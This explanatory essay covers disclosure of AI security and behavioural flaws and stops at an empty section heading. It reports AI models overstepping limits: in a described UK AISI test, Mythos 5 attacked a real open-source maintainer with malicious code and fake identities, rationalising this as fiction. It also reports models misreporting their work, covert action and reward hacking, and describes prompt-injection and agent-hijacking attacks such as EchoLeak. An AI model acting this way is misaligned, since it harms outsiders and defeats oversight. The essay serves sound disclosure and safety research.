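# How independent evaluators disclose flaws in AI systems: security flaws and behavioural flaws

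## Disclosure and the kinds of flaw found in AI systems

Independent evaluators are people and organisations outside an AI developer, the company that builds an AI system and offers it to users, who test the developer's systems for flaws. Some do this without being invited, while others work under contract or for a government. Disclosure means sharing information about a flaw they find, along with any advice on avoiding or repairing it, first with a few people and perhaps eventually with everyone. The software security field developed its disclosure practices over several decades. The AI field has adopted some of them, but it isn't obvious how well they fit, because many flaws in AI systems are not bugs in the ordinary sense.

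An evaluator who finds a flaw can tell the developer, usually the only party able to repair the system. The evaluator can also tell other companies, because a flaw in one model can recur in dozens of products built on the same technology, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The person who finds the flaw has rarely checked those other products. Another option is to tell a government agency, which may have authority over the developer or systems of its own to protect. Publishing the finding immediately informs users and attackers at the same time. The evaluator can also stay silent, by choice or because of a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the signer to reveal stated information.

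Evaluators can combine these options, and the timing of disclosure matters as much as the audience. A developer who receives a private report with a publication date is in a very different position from one who receives a private report without a date. Most of the long dispute over disclosure in software security was about the publication date.

### How software security came to coordinated disclosure

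In the early years of networked computing, people who found a security flaw in a program told the vendor privately and took no further action. In November 1988, the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, spread through research and defence computers. Communications of the ACM dates the founding of the Computer Emergency Response Team, at Carnegie Mellon University, to 14 November, less than two weeks later. DARPA (1988), the US defence research agency that set up the team, announced the next month that the team would serve, among other things, as a focal point for identifying and repairing vulnerabilities. The team's coordination centre, CERT/CC, took in reports, checked them, alerted the vendors and published the details once a fix existed.

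The security writer Schneier (2001) argued in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* that vendors had no reason to hurry because CERT/CC published nothing until there was a fix. In this account, holes stayed open for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who spoke up. The frustration led to the full-disclosure movement, whose members posted everything they knew to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Critics predicted chaos, but an article from USENIX (1999), an association of computing professionals, replied that six years had passed and the Internet had not collapsed.

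Schneier plotted the danger from a single vulnerability against time. The curve is low while nobody knows about the vulnerability, climbs as word spreads, and jumps when somebody writes a tool that lets unskilled people exploit it. It falls once the vendor ships a fix, but never to zero, because many machines go unpatched. Schneier called the area under this curve the "window of exposure". The two camps disagreed about how to reduce it. Supporters of secrecy tried to keep the curve low by limiting who knew about the vulnerability, while those who favoured publication hoped to shorten it by shaming the vendor into a quick fix.

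Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called full disclosure "information anarchy" in 2001. He pointed to worms such as Code Red, which attackers had written after researchers demonstrated the holes the worms exploited. Schneier answered that attackers had sometimes known of a hole for months or years before the vendor did, so silence protected users less than it seemed to. But the two sides disagreed less in practice than their rhetoric suggested. Schneier wanted researchers to give vendors a few weeks' notice, and thought it irresponsible to release easy-to-use attack tools. CERT/CC was by then giving vendors 45 days, and Microsoft was proposing 30.

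A common list of vulnerabilities and a fixed deadline for publishing them made the compromise workable. MITRE, a US non-profit research corporation, proposed the list, which gave each known vulnerability its own identifier so that finder, vendor and user could be sure they were discussing the same one. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), as the list is called, opened to the public in September 1999 with 321 entries, according to CVE's *History*. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that hunts for vulnerabilities in widely used software, explained that its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, so the team began giving vendors 90 days and publishing at the deadline whether or not a fix was ready. By 2019 vendors were meeting the deadline on 97.7% of its reports, as Willis (2020) wrote for the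 team. Some of that may be favouritism, as Project Zero acknowledges that certain vendors moved its reports ahead of others that carried no deadline. Ninety days became the customary figure, although The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports a veteran researcher's view that AI has undercut it.

The resulting practice is called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the developer privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. The agreed wait between the private report and publication is the embargo. People use the term "coordinated disclosure" differently, so they can seem to disagree when they don't. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* uses it for a timeline that the finder and vendor negotiate. It classes a timeline that the finder imposes as "responsible" disclosure, a label CERT/CC considers too vague. Project Zero reserves "coordinated"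 for arrangements in which the vendor alone sets the date, and so presents its own deadline as an alternative. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) uses the term in its glossary in a broad sense that covers all of these arrangements.

### What counts as a flaw

The CVE programme built its list around vulnerabilities, which it defines fairly narrowly. Under its definition, which Cattell and colleagues quote, a vulnerability is a problem in a software, firmware, hardware or service component that comes from an exploitable weakness and damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means that somebody can read or alter what they shouldn't, or stop the component working. A hiring model that marks down women's applications does none of these things, so it would be hard to classify as a vulnerability, however much harm it does.

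Several researchers therefore prefer the word "flaw" for AI. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind a shared reporting form for AI flaws, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. It also defines three narrower terms. An incident is an event that has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The definition of a vulnerability opens with the same words as that of a hazard, but the two terms differ in who uses them. Safety engineers say "hazard", while security professionals say "vulnerability" when referring to software threats.

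A medical chatbot's tendency to sometimes invent drug doses is both a flaw and a hazard. If a patient takes a wrong dose and falls ill, that is an incident. The system has a vulnerability in the CVE sense only if an attacker can exploit a weakness in it. "Flaw" is the broadest of the four terms because it applies even if no one intends harm and none has occurred.

Cattell and colleagues define a flaw more narrowly, as unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. Their definition depends on what the developer wrote down about the model's purpose, and it excludes bugs in the software around the model. The wider definition avoids both limits, but somebody has to decide what the "implicit" policies are. Longpre and colleagues concede that this involves judgements about acceptable AI behaviour that others may dispute.

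Disclosure practice depends on whether a flaw is a security flaw or a behavioural flaw. A security flaw is a reproducible weakness that lets someone breach the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data. A behavioural flaw is an undesirable tendency in what a model says or does, such as deception, fabrication or bias, and it can appear without an attacker.

### Four kinds of AI flaw

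An AI product includes a trained model and a good deal of ordinary software, which has bugs. For example, a storage error might cause a chat service to show one customer another customer's conversations. The remedy is a patch, as it would be for any website. Cattell and colleagues point to CVE entries for NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch, code libraries that many machine-learning systems run on.

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a model reads, which can make the model act against its user's interests. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise their email, and one message might contain an instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger.

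Attackers can combine the two kinds of flaw. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found two conventional vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought the product's other defences made them useless to an attacker. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure* (2025), the team then combined them with an agent-hijacking attack, a form of prompt injection, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites.

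A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The person typing it is the one who wants the forbidden result. For instance, a chatbot declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, then explains it when the same person rewords the request. Researchers call a jailbreak universal if it works across many harmful requests.

A behavioural flaw can appear without anyone trying to provoke it. The simplest example in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) is a model that pretends to have completed a task it never did. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, measured a broader tendency they called covert action, which means deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. OpenAI's o3 model did this in 13% of test cases. Extra training reduced the rate to 0.4% but did not eliminate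 the behaviour. A report of a behavioural flaw is a claim about how often it occurs, whereas someone reporting a storage error can show that it exists and later that it is gone.

Bugs in the surrounding software and prompt injections are clearly security flaws, because both give an outsider access to data or controls that belong to someone else. A model misreporting its own work is not a security flaw, because nobody attacked anything. People disagree about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers often exclude them from their security reporting channels. Two British government bodies, however, have backed public disclosure programmes for them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

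### Four kinds of evaluator

What evaluators can do with a finding depends heavily on what the developer let them see and what they promised in return.

An uninvited researcher has the same access as any customer and has agreed only to the terms of use. Probing a model for harmful output breaks developers' usage policies, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave note, so the researcher may lose the account or face a legal threat. The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a promise by the developer not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and keep to stated rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* welcomes reports of potential vulnerabilities from researchers acting in good faith. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it much less clear whether protections of this kind cover someone who reports a jailbreak.

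A bounty participant reports flaws through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports within a stated scope. OpenAI runs one for vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws in its systems. Participants mostly test the same product that customers use, but to be paid, they must accept the programme's rules on what they may test and often on what they may say afterwards.

Contracted evaluators test by arrangement with the developer, and embedded evaluators work inside the company, with internal accounts and staff to question. The arrangement need not involve a fee. METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from advanced models, takes no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it access and free use of their models. Six METR staff now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level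 access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it has a redaction right, a contractual power to remove passages from an evaluator's report before publication. METR may publicly challenge a redaction if it doesn't reveal what the passage contained.

OpenAI signed up four embedded assessors in November 2026, each on different terms. Apollo Research has a team of six inside the company for four months. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the team members and chooses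 which staff they may speak to.

Government institutes, chiefly CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), test under voluntary agreements with developers and can have extensive access. The law firm Burges Salmon describes UK AISI testing OpenAI's safeguards using "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual training to refuse, and with access to the safety monitor's reasoning. UK AISI says its work with developers is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems, both of which an institute could do without publishing anything.

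In Anthropic's tiers for evaluators, freedom to publish increases with access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish, while METR, in the highest tier, has the most access and needs no approval. Bargaining power and trust probably explain these terms better than any rule about protecting secrets does.

### Two meanings of "before public release"

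Writers on testing often say that an evaluator reported a flaw "before public release", which can mean before anyone publishes the finding or before the developer launches the model. OpenAI was referring to the launch when it stated, in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), that outside testers had received early versions of o3. An embargo delays publication of the finding, and the model may already have been on sale for a year.

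CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent before its launch and later attacked the released product. OpenAI could therefore learn of a flaw before the public did, but after customers were already exposed to it. It is clearer to use "before public release" only for the finding and "before launch" for the model.

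## The case for treating security flaws like software bugs

Security flaws in AI systems resemble ordinary software bugs in the ways that make private reporting work. A single working demonstration proves that the flaw exists, so the finder and the developer don't need to argue about how often it occurs. One company runs the affected code, so the finder knows whom to contact. That company can change the code and repeat the demonstration to check the fix. Until the company fixes the flaw, the details help attackers more than users, because attackers can act on them while most users can only wait.

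Most of the argument depends on that last point. If users could protect themselves, an early public warning might be justified even though it helps attackers. But users of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Word and Teams, could do very little about EchoLeak, a prompt-injection flaw that the start-up Aim Security found in January 2025. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When Copilot later drew on that email to answer the employee's question, it could send confidential data out of the company without the employee clicking on anything. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) states that, as far as Aim Security knew, neither administrator settings nor careful use could have prevented the attack. A public warning that January would have left customers with little choice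 but to stop using Copilot.

### EchoLeak from report to publication

Coordinated disclosure starts with validation, in which the finder confirms a suspected flaw in a way another engineer can repeat. Aim's team took about three months to reverse-engineer Copilot, co-founder Adir Gruss said in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). Companies that report many flaws add an internal check. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews every report before it goes out. A typical report covers the damage the flaw can do, the versions it affects and, where possible, the steps to reproduce it.

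Aim then reported EchoLeak privately to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates flaws in all of Microsoft's products. Many software projects keep public bug lists, and filing a report there publishes it. OpenAI avoids public lists by default and prefers security mailboxes or private reports.

The developer first has to acknowledge the report, which means confirming receipt and deciding whether the problem is real. According to Gruss, Microsoft told Aim that the finding was "super groundbreaking". The two sides can then agree on an embargo. Aim decided to withhold its research until Microsoft had completely fixed the flaw, and hoped that publication would then prompt other vendors with similar weaknesses to act.

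By Gruss's count, the fix took five months, which he considered very long for such a flaw. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Microsoft first attempted a fix in April, then found further problems in May. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the full repair to May. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. If Aim had held Microsoft to the customary 90 days, it would have published by 1 May at the latest, before the repair was finished, though a deadline might have made Microsoft work faster.

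According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public copy of the record, Microsoft also reserved an identifier for the flaw on 9 April 2025 and published the entry on 11 June. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 ("critical") on CVSS, a standard formula for severity, while analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 ("high"). Microsoft judged that the attack crossed from one security zone into another and could alter some data, and the analysts judged that it did neither. So people can still disagree about how severe a flaw is after a reproducible demonstration has settled that it exists.

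The entry lists no version number for Copilot. Administrators of installed software compare their version with the one in the record to see whether to update, but for a service that runs only on the developer's servers, the record mostly serves as public history.

Microsoft released its advisory and Aim published its research on 11 June. Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers, and three days later the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation. Reddy and Gujral conclude that coordinated disclosure prevented harm. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because nobody knows whether an attacker would have used the flaw if Aim had published earlier. The dates do show that the flaw stayed secret for about five months and that Microsoft finished the repair before outsiders could read how the attack worked.

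### What one repair leaves open

EchoLeak had a discrete fix, but this is much less true of prompt injection in general. Gruss told Goldman that the underlying fault is that AI agents handle trusted and untrusted data together, and that a lasting fix would mean redesigning the agents. Willison (2025), a software developer commenting on Ravia's article, described EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

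Microsoft 365 Copilot had a similar flaw before EchoLeak. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a survey of prompt-injection attacks, a researcher found the flaw in February 2024 and reported it privately, and Microsoft fixed it in July 2024. As with EchoLeak, an attacker's email could lead Copilot to expose data from the user's inbox, although the user had to click a link. A year after EchoLeak, Microsoft listed another flaw in the same product, again under the title *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). The 2024 case makes it less convincing that EchoLeak took long to fix because it was new, since Microsoft had already spent about five months on a related problem.

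The comparison with software bugs still holds, because ordinary bugs also recur in families. Ravia draws a parallel with buffer overflows, an old type of bug in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Once engineers had identified one variety, the stack overflow, they could build a defence that makes it impossible to exploit in most circumstances, but they needed published examples to do so. On this view, each private report gets one flaw fixed, and publishing it afterwards lets other developers look for the same flaw and work on the whole family.

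But publication also shows attackers how to target products whose developers haven't looked for the flaw yet. A private report to Microsoft doesn't help another company whose assistant has the same weakness. Anthropic has a policy for flaws its models find in other people's software, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. When a finding affects many projects, Anthropic aims to give all their maintainers the information and support they need before the finding becomes public. That seems better for prompt injection than reporting to one company, although each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

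### How long finders wait

Anthropic currently gives the recipients of its reports 90 days before it discloses a flaw. For reports it sends from 1 January 2027, it will cut this to 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest. If a patch comes out earlier, Anthropic will disclose the flaw then, but will generally hold back the full technical details for another 30 days so that users can install the patch. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the target remains seven days, with a possible seven more for a maintainer who is working on a fix.

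OpenAI commits to no timeline. It usually publishes only with the recipient's consent, but makes exceptions for cases such as active exploitation, a recipient who doesn't respond or act diligently, and a public interest in disclosure. The *Responsible disclosure policy* of HiddenLayer, an AI security firm, falls between the two, with a 60-day window. The table also draws on Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, which compares Anthropic's old and new deadlines.

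| | Anthropic, reports sent before 2027 | Anthropic, reports sent from 2027 | HiddenLayer | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days | 60 days | No fixed date |
| Other flaws | 90 days | 45 days | 60 days | No fixed date |
| Recipient doesn't answer | Outside coordinator after 30 days | Outside coordinator after 15 days | Publication after 45 days | May publish |
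| Attackers already exploiting the flaw | 7 days | 7 days | May publish sooner | May publish |
| Wait between patch and full details | 45 days | 30 days | None stated | None stated |

Anthropic and OpenAI both expect AI models to find more bugs, but they reach opposite conclusions about how long maintainers should have to fix them before disclosure. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI said its models would find more bugs, and more complicated ones, which maintainers might need longer to repair properly. Anthropic reasons that if its model can find a bug, somebody else's model probably can too, so the bug won't stay private for months. It also expects AI to speed up repairs. OpenAI announced its position in June 2025, before most of the evidence on rediscovery described below.

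These two policies cover flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI find in other people's software. They don't set any deadline for either company to fix its own products, and Anthropic handles reports about its own systems under a separate policy. HiddenLayer covers both cases in one document, which gives other companies 60 days but asks anyone who finds a flaw in HiddenLayer's products for at least 90.

Still, much of the policies would suit a security flaw in an AI system. An evaluator could set a date for acknowledgement, a default deadline, an extension for a developer who is making progress and a much shorter limit once attacks begin. Waiting to publish details after a patch is harder to justify for a hosted service like Copilot, because the developer updates everyone at once. It makes more sense for a model that people have downloaded, since the developer can't update their copies.

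### What a longer embargo risks

An embargo protects users only until attackers find the flaw on their own. If attackers have the same chance p of finding it each month, regardless of earlier months, their chance of finding it within n months is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 2% a month, the risk over a three-month embargo is about 6%, which many people would accept in return for a careful repair. At 20% a month, the risk is about 49% over three months and 20% over one month. Over five months, roughly the length of the EchoLeak embargo, the risk would be about 10% at the lower rate and 67% at the higher one.

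These rates are only illustrative, but one case from 2026 suggests that the higher one isn't absurd. The Decoder reports that the security researcher Himanshu Anand told an online store about a flaw that let customers check out without paying, and learned that ten people had reported it before him within six weeks. Eleven reports in six weeks is about eight a month. If one attacker found the flaw for every thirty people who reported it, the chance of an attacker finding it in any given month was a little over 20%. This was a single flaw, and probably an easy one to spot, so it says little about the average. A flaw like EchoLeak, which came out of three months' work by specialists, presumably had fewer independent finders, at least in early 2025.

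Even when the rediscovery rate is high, a short deadline can give attackers more time with an unrepaired flaw if the fix isn't ready when the deadline arrives. At the 20% monthly rate, if a repair takes three months and the finder stays quiet, attackers hold the unrepaired flaw for about one month on average (counting the month in which they find it as a full month). If the finder publishes everything after one month and the repair still takes three, the average rises to 2.2 months, because attackers certainly have the flaw for the last two. But if the deadline gets the developer to finish within the first month, the average falls to 0.2 months.

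If the rediscovery rate is 20% a month, a one-month deadline therefore reduces the attackers' expected time with the flaw only if it has at least about a 58% chance of producing the fix in time. At 2% a month, it needs about a 95% chance. The calculation leaves out anything users might do to protect themselves after a warning, which would favour earlier publication. Vendors met Project Zero's 90-day deadline often enough to exceed both thresholds. It is unclear whether they would meet a 30-day deadline as often, or whether an unpaid maintainer could meet one at all.

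### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

Embargoes can also fail because the repair reveals the flaw. Anand used the published security patches for React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, to build a working exploit in 30 minutes with a language model's help. Experienced engineers used to need days for this, according to The Decoder. Anyone who publishes a patch in open code should therefore assume that attackers can soon work out what it repairs, even if the finder has published nothing.

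Two flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, made the problem urgent in spring 2026. The Xint Code team found one of them, Copy Fail, with an AI scan that took an hour, and published it in late April. A 732-byte script could use it to give an attacker full control of a machine running almost any distribution (packaged version) of Linux released since 2017. The Decoder reports that within days Iranian attackers were using it to hijack servers.

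Several people then wanted to know what warning the finders had given. In *Re: Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, James (2026), a developer of the Gentoo distribution, asked what exactly they had told the kernel's security team. Greg KH (2026) replied for the team in the same discussion that its role ends once a bug is fixed and the fix is merged into the main version of Linux. He said the team announces nothing, however dangerous the bug is, and has worked this way for most of the time since 2005. A finder who wants the distributions to have patches ready must therefore warn them separately.

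Hyunwoo Kim, who found Dirty Frag, did warn them. Dirty Frag combines two flaws. Like Copy Fail, it lets an ordinary user take full control of a machine on most major distributions, according to Tok (2026) in *Another Universal Linux Local Privilege Escalation (LPE) Vulnerability*. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* reports that Kim told the kernel's maintainers about both flaws privately on 29 and 30 April and sent patches to the kernel networking mailing list. On 7 May Kim gave the details to a private list for the distributions. According to a timeline that a commenter reproduced under flipped's post *Dirtyfrag*, they agreed on a five-day embargo, but Kim would publish sooner if a third party did so first. A third party published an exploit for one of the flaws that same day, and Kim released the rest with the distributions' agreement. No distribution had a patch ready, according to The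 Decoder. By the next day, Microsoft's *Active attack* (2026) was reporting limited activity by real attackers.

The Decoder presents this as a case of rediscovery, in which outsiders had found the same class of flaw on their own. SiCk (2026), who built one of the early exploits, gave a different account in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, writing that the repair for one of the flaws was already in the kernel's public code and that another researcher had publicly compared it to Copy Fail. SiCk reported working out what the repair was for by reading it, then building an exploit without knowing that an embargo existed. SiCk had an obvious reason to deny breaking an embargo, but the account is consistent with Kim's timeline, in which information about the other flaw became public on 29 April, eight days before the embargo began. James thanked SiCk for correcting the record and concluded that people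 are now going very quickly from fixes to exploits.

If SiCk is right, the distributions were trying to keep secret something anyone could already read. This makes Dirty Frag good evidence against keeping an embargo after a repair has appeared in open code, but weaker evidence against embargoes on flaws in hosted AI services. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers, where outsiders couldn't study the change. But AI products also contain plenty of open-source code, and flaws in that code can leak as Dirty Frag did.

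### Reports that outrun repairs

Repairs can fall far behind reports. According to Anthropic's public dashboard of flaws its Claude models have found in open-source software, the company had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects by 2 November 2026. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them (about 71%) and, to Anthropic's knowledge, had patched 629 (about 12%).

The 12% figure understates how willing maintainers are to repair real flaws. Many reports may have been too recent for maintainers to have finished a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the findings directly to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. Maintainers can also decide that a genuine bug isn't worth repairing, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. But the figure also makes the process look more effective than it is, because a patch counts as soon as the project releases it, whether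 or not users install it.

The finder has a backlog as well. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and the security firms it hired had checked 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 6,009 of these as real, but only 1,862 had been sent to maintainers. Anthropic says human checking is the slowest step. In the meantime, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, a string of characters computed from the details that doesn't reveal them. Once the details are public, anyone can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed them. An evaluator who finds a flaw in an AI system could also publish a fingerprint of it during an embargo.

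Maintainers have the strongest objection to shorter deadlines. They often look after the software alone or in small groups, and they now receive far more reports than before. Greg KH couldn't remember whether Copy Fail had arrived with a working exploit, because that was "hundreds, if not thousands, of reports ago". If maintainers can't meet a shorter deadline, the finder has to either publish unfixed flaws or wait past the deadline.

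Help Net Security reports that Anthropic was still withholding reports of high- and critical-severity flaws that had passed its 90-day deadline, and was giving the maintainers 30 more days. Project Zero, by contrast, built its record by publishing on the day its deadline expired. But many of its reports went to large companies with paid security staff, while Anthropic's dashboard covers open-source projects.

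Anthropic accepts that shorter deadlines will put more pressure on maintainers, so it offers them help. It includes a proposed patch where it can, agrees on a pace with a project before sending a large batch of reports, and may extend a deadline by 14 days for a maintainer who is making progress. It will work out a separate schedule for flaws that are unusually hard to repair, such as those in critical infrastructure. These measures should help, but a 12% patch rate is far below the 58% in the calculation above. AI-written patches would have to close much of that gap for a 30-day deadline to make open-source users safer.

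The objection is weaker when the recipient is a large AI developer, which can pay people to handle reports and can update a hosted service for everyone at once. Microsoft had both advantages and still took until May to repair EchoLeak. HiddenLayer would have allowed it 60 days, with an extension for visible progress. A company of Microsoft's size could probably have met that deadline if it had put the right people on the problem in January.

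## The case for judging behavioural flaws one at a time

Private reporting suited EchoLeak because of features that behavioural flaws often lack. An evaluator can only estimate how often a model lies about its work, and a developer who retrains the model will struggle to show that the lying has stopped. Secrecy may also achieve nothing except withholding information that users need. Longpre and colleagues note that the existing system for coordinated disclosure lacks precedents for many cases specific to machine learning.

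An evaluator who judges each case separately can still tell the developer first, and often should, but does not assume that every finding must start with a private report and a fixed wait.

### How many runs it takes

If a model misbehaves with probability p on each independent attempt at a task (a run), the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula that gives an attacker's chance of rediscovering a flaw. If the behaviour occurs once in 1,000 runs, an evaluator who does 100 runs has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. The chance rises to 63% at 1,000 runs and reaches 95% at about 3,000. Rates this low still matter for a popular product, because an agent that handles a million tasks a day would misbehave about a thousand times daily.

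Clean results are just as hard to interpret. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. The bound is about 3% after 100 clean runs and 0.1% after 3,000. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage when they tested four frontier models as coding assistants on AI safety research. If they had done 300 runs per model (a number chosen only for illustration), the true rate could still be as high as 1%, and it could be higher on tasks unlike the ones they tested.

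Some flaws are common enough to find quickly. According to The Decoder, METR tested OpenAI's o3 for three weeks before launch and found reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task) in about 1–2% of test cases. At those rates, an evaluator needs 150 to 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Reading 3,000 transcripts takes a long time, so evaluators often use another model to flag the suspicious ones. Suppose the behaviour occurs in 3 of the 3,000 runs, and the judging model catches all three but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs. It will flag about 33 runs, of which about 30 will be false alarms. An evaluator who published the raw count would report a rate of 1.1% when the true rate is 0.1%.

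ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's government AI safety institute, recommends that people spot-check the judging model's output and that almost all results have confidence intervals. In its example, a model that scores 83 out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better.

### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026, UK AISI tested seven models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a target such as a protected piece of data. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents had internet access and the developers' filters against hacking were off. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took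 the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. It submitted the code to an open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

UK AISI noticed the activity on 28 July and published on 4 August. Before publishing, it told GitHub, the site that hosts the project, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted. The most urgent notice therefore went to people whom the product had targeted but who had never used it.

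Both developers responded within a day. Anthropic pointed to the test's "deliberately permissive conditions" and said it had no evidence that the model had escaped its secure environment, according to Gökmen's *AI models used fake identities to target real people during testing* (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. These first responses were mostly about the test. By the end of August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was analysing the incident in depth.

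It was debatable whether the model had broken a rule. UK AISI had not told the agents to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the intended scope. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under those conditions. UK AISI accepts that its choices contributed, but some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. Most people would also think a rule against attacking strangers is too obvious to need stating. It was harder to tell whether the model thought the strangers were fictional, and in August UK AISI said its evidence on this was mixed.

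### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took up that question for UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from it. The researchers had Mythos 5's work summarised just before it submitted the malicious code, then added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test, or that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions so that nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack was in scope and whether it would harm a real person.

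With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to answer more than half the time that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it kept attacking. Even with all 16 edits, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section that explicitly ruled out an attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 30%).

The researchers also compiled 15 types of clearly invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding tool, although many human programmers use such tools. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model tested. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real, and they call the pattern "motivated reasoning".

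Anthropic did its own replays and published them on the same day, 23 October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The two teams had shared findings while they worked, so their results aren't fully independent, but they agree that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to this behaviour in this situation. Anthropic had reached a similar diagnosis in September, when it identified "biased reasoning" and recklessness in separate incidents of its own.

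UK AISI therefore published what had happened within a week and took another eleven weeks to publish an explanation. METR had proposed something similar in July. According to The Decoder, METR accepted that a full investigation of an incident could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower early investigations could give the public the basic facts sooner. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that disclosing the incident was right, although UK AISI should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start. UK AISI's August account was incomplete, but UK AISI stated the main uncertainty clearly in it and reduced that uncertainty with the October study. An embargo until October would have produced a better first report but left other evaluators, who often used the same permissive settings, without a warning for nearly three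 months.

### Why retraining isn't a patch

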